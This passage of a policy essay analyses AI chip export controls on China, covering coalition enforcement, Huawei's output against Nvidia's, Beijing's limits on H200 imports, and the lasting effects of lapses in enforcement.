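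Belfield finds the AI chip supply chain more concentrated than the one for nuclear technology. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. Nuclear suppliers control some goods because they have both civilian and military uses, and each of those goods has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

A coalition this small is fairly easy to watch. If one of ASML's most advanced machines turned up in a Chinese factory, everyone would know which company had built it and which government should have stopped it. By contrast, 248 companies bought Iraqi oil under Oil-for-Food, and a trader that dropped out was easy to replace. Each government in the chip coalition also has only a few others to worry about, which should limit the suspicion that, in Drezner's account, leads one member after another to give up.

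But one member's change of mind can do more damage, because a single supplier may be able to meet all of the target's needs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei. A memory maker could double Huawei's supply by selling it 1.4 per cent as much as Nvidia has. The other memory makers would then give up sales without preventing much.

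If South Korea stopped enforcing its controls, Dutch and Japanese controls would still hold China back, because a chipmaker needs every input. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese companies could supply, it would still produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. Huawei's processors would still be weaker, because its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the best machines.

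The other members of the chip coalition cannot make up for an American decision to sell to China, because their own controls would not stop a finished American chip from working. McGuire points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the H200 contains a type of memory that companies may not export to China separately, so when the United States licensed the H200, it let that memory through as well. By contrast, when the United States relaxed its rules on Russian oil in 2026, European governments could keep their own sanctions, and Russia still lost most of its European market.

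Even a very small coalition can miss a large violation. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and Huawei's 910C chip uses two. If every die worked, that was enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs, nearly twice the number of AI chips Huawei produced in 2025. Enforcers had to watch only one company to catch this violation, yet it lasted long enough to supply Huawei for years.

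### China's limits on imports

Governments that impose embargoes usually assume that the target wants to trade. Iraq wanted to sell its oil, and Russia still does. The Chinese government, however, has restricted purchases of American AI chips even when the United States allowed them. In September 2025, two months after the Trump administration promised to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel their orders. When the United States eased its licensing rules for the H200 the following January, White House adviser David Sacks was already saying that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

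The Chinese government relented a little in July 2026 and let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek apply to buy H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might stay below 200,000. In Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), analysts said the government wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

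Deliveries were slow. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). A month later ByteDance and Tencent had received 10,000 chips each, Moon (2026) reported in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. Most of the chips covered by each company's American licence had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

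By November several large companies had about 10,000 H200s each, but about 600,000 were still held up in Hong Kong. Those held-up chips had roughly two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Small numbers of H200s had also entered the mainland through intermediaries, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

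Industrial policy explains the details of China's H200 restrictions better than bargaining does. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That was a reasonable guess in December 2025, and the United States did go on to offer the H200. China then restricted the H200 too, and may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, which the United States still withheld. But officials allowed some H200s for training, for which Chinese chips are weakest, while wanting companies to run finished models on Chinese chips. A government that was only bargaining would have had less reason to treat the two uses differently.

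Chinese companies still want American hardware. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion. It is unclear whether they will receive them all.

### How many chips China makes, and how good they are

Chinese chipmakers are growing quickly. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments fell 44 per cent to 678,000. Four smaller Chinese suppliers together had 19 per cent of the market. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put the share of all Chinese suppliers at more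 than half.

These figures count chips, which makes Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is. Kessler said few H200s had arrived, so most of the Nvidia chips were presumably weaker products. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates to compare the two companies' total output.

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
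| Peak speed of a leading chip, in 4-bit operations a second | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 13.5 × 10¹⁵ |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power. At the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates, that figure would reach only 6 per cent. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The comparison leaves out software, where Nvidia has a further advantage.

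Huawei cannot make enough chips for its customers. It recently raised the price of one version of its Ascend 950 chip by 60 per cent, blaming a component shortage, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of these chips in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. But DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips.

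*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia had about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. The shortage of memory should ease as Chinese suppliers expand, but SMIC will still lack the best lithography machines, and Chinese companies probably won't produce their own before the 2030s. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking layers of circuits. Its first AI chip to use the technique is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

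Forecasts of Chinese output have sometimes been too low. McGuire's central estimate for 2026 was one million chips, a third less than Epoch AI now expects from Huawei. His conclusion still holds because Nvidia's lead is so large. Even in his most optimistic scenario, in which Huawei made two million chips, Huawei would have produced only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

### How substitution changes the case for enforcement

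As China makes more of its own chips, a foreign seller has fewer sales to gain by defecting, but a coalition also prevents less harm by refusing to sell. In the earlier inequality, this substitution lowers both G, the gain a member gives up, and B, the harm that its own enforcement prevents.

Suppose that without Chinese chips, B would be 6, G would be 4 and C, the cost of policing, would be 1. If Chinese suppliers met a growing share of demand with equally good chips, B and G would fall in proportion, but the cost of inspectors and investigations might stay the same.

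| Share of demand met by Chinese chips | B | G + C | What the member does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | Enforces |
| A quarter | 4.5 | 4 | Enforces |
| Half | 3 | 3 | Could go either way |
| Three-quarters | 1.5 | 2 | Stops |

The member would stop enforcing the restriction even though its companies had less to gain from selling than at the start. Officials would conclude that the restriction no longer achieved enough to be worth the trouble. This differs from the fatigue that sets in when companies wear a government down, because lobbying would play little part.

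Substitution can also make enforcement easier if Chinese chips are good enough for some uses but not for the dangerous ones. Suppose half of G comes from chips for running models and nearly all of B comes from preventing advanced training. If Chinese chips met the demand for running models but could not be used for advanced training, G would fall from 4 to 2, B would stay close to 6, and the margin would grow from 1 to about 3. China is closer to this position than to the one in the table, since its developers run many models on Chinese chips but still prefer Nvidia's for training.

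Black-market prices also suggest that Chinese chips are poor substitutes for now. AsiaOne reported that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. If Huawei's chips did the same job, buyers would have little reason to pay so much. Chinese import limits have reduced what Nvidia can earn legally while helping to raise what smugglers can charge. A coalition that relaxed its policing because China was refusing licensed chips would be mistaken.

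Governments can lose interest in export controls before domestic chips have replaced many foreign ones. McGuire writes that concern about Huawei becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia contributed to the decision to sell the H200. Forecasts can add to that concern, such as the one reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, which would leave little of the market to foreign companies. Yet a country can buy nearly all its chips at home and still be very short of computing power, so officials who watch market share may give up on controls that are still working.

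A refusal to buy is also easier to reverse than self-reliance. China cannot quickly build a better chip, but it could approve the H200s in Hong Kong in a day. If the United States lifted its controls because China was not buying, it would be relying on the Chinese government to keep blocking purchases.

### Do controls or sales do more to speed self-reliance?

Supporters of sales argue that controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. According to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, said in 2025 that export controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain or risk becoming obsolete. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chip production sped up as American controls tightened, and suggests that scarcity led Chinese developers to do more with less compute. The correlation between controls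 and production is hard to interpret because demand for AI chips was growing fast everywhere in the same years.

McGuire disagrees, arguing that the controls are making Huawei fall further behind. His best evidence is that Huawei's new chip, the Ascend 950, has less processing power on paper than the older 910C. Epoch AI attributes this to a change in who makes the dies. TSMC reportedly made many of those in the 910C, but Huawei now relies much more on SMIC. SMIC's process produces more defects, so Huawei probably chose smaller dies to get more working ones.

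Much of the disagreement comes from treating different controls as one policy. Banning sales of Nvidia's chips to China encourages self-reliance because it gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have to win. A ban on selling chipmaking machines and memory obstructs self-reliance by limiting how many chips Huawei can make for those customers. An increase in Chinese production therefore does not prove that the whole policy has backfired.

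While Huawei is short of components, extra customers mostly let it raise prices. Selling H200s to China would therefore take little production away from Huawei today, but would immediately give Chinese developers much more compute. This is consistent with the IDC figures, which show Nvidia's shipments falling by about 530,000 chips in a year while Huawei's rose by no more than 270,000. Smaller Chinese companies made up some of the difference, though their chips may not be as good.

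The administration's case for keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips is stronger over a longer period. Without competition from Nvidia, Huawei can charge higher prices and invest the money. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, which is one reason developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. Cheap and plentiful Nvidia chips might preserve that preference for years.

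But sales can only do this if the Chinese government permits them. Beijing pressed Chinese companies to avoid Nvidia in September 2025, just after the United States had loosened its controls, and restricted the H200 after the United States loosened them again. China has pursued self-reliance under both tight and loose American rules. The evidence since 2025 therefore favours the view that controls on machines and memory slow China down more than chip sales would. It is weaker evidence on whether the chip ban, taken alone, does more good than harm over a decade.

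### What remains after a lapse

If a coalition stops enforcing an oil embargo for three months, the target earns extra revenue until buyers leave again. The money may have paid for weapons by then, so the lapse can have lasting effects, but the target needs new sales to keep going.

A chip keeps working after trade stops. The H100 was four years old in 2026 and still about twice as fast as Huawei's newest chip, and the H200's rising price in China suggests that age has not made it much less useful. The United States could ban further H200 sales, but it could not take back the chips already in Chinese data centres. It would have little more control over the 600,000 in Hong Kong, which is Chinese territory.

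Parts can have a similar effect. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) described Huawei's stockpiles of dies as "die banks". Huawei also bought large amounts of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung before the United States restricted exports of it in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the remaining stock, plus memory smuggled in during 2025, would be enough for about 430,000 chips in 2026. That is more than a quarter of Huawei's expected output for the year. Huawei bought much of that memory before the rule existed.

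The effect of a lapse in enforcement shrinks as the world's computing capacity grows. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a delivery equal to 10 per cent of the world's capacity would equal about 3 per cent a year later and less than 1 per cent after two years. A coalition that only wants to stay ahead of China can therefore recover from a short lapse, provided its own capacity keeps growing.

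An agreement that bans training above a fixed size has no such remedy. At peak speed, 600,000 H200s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in about 28 minutes, and they could do it just as quickly three years later. World computing capacity would also grow more slowly under such an agreement, so chips delivered during a lapse would lose relative importance less quickly. The other members would have to find those chips or persuade the government holding them to place them under inspection.
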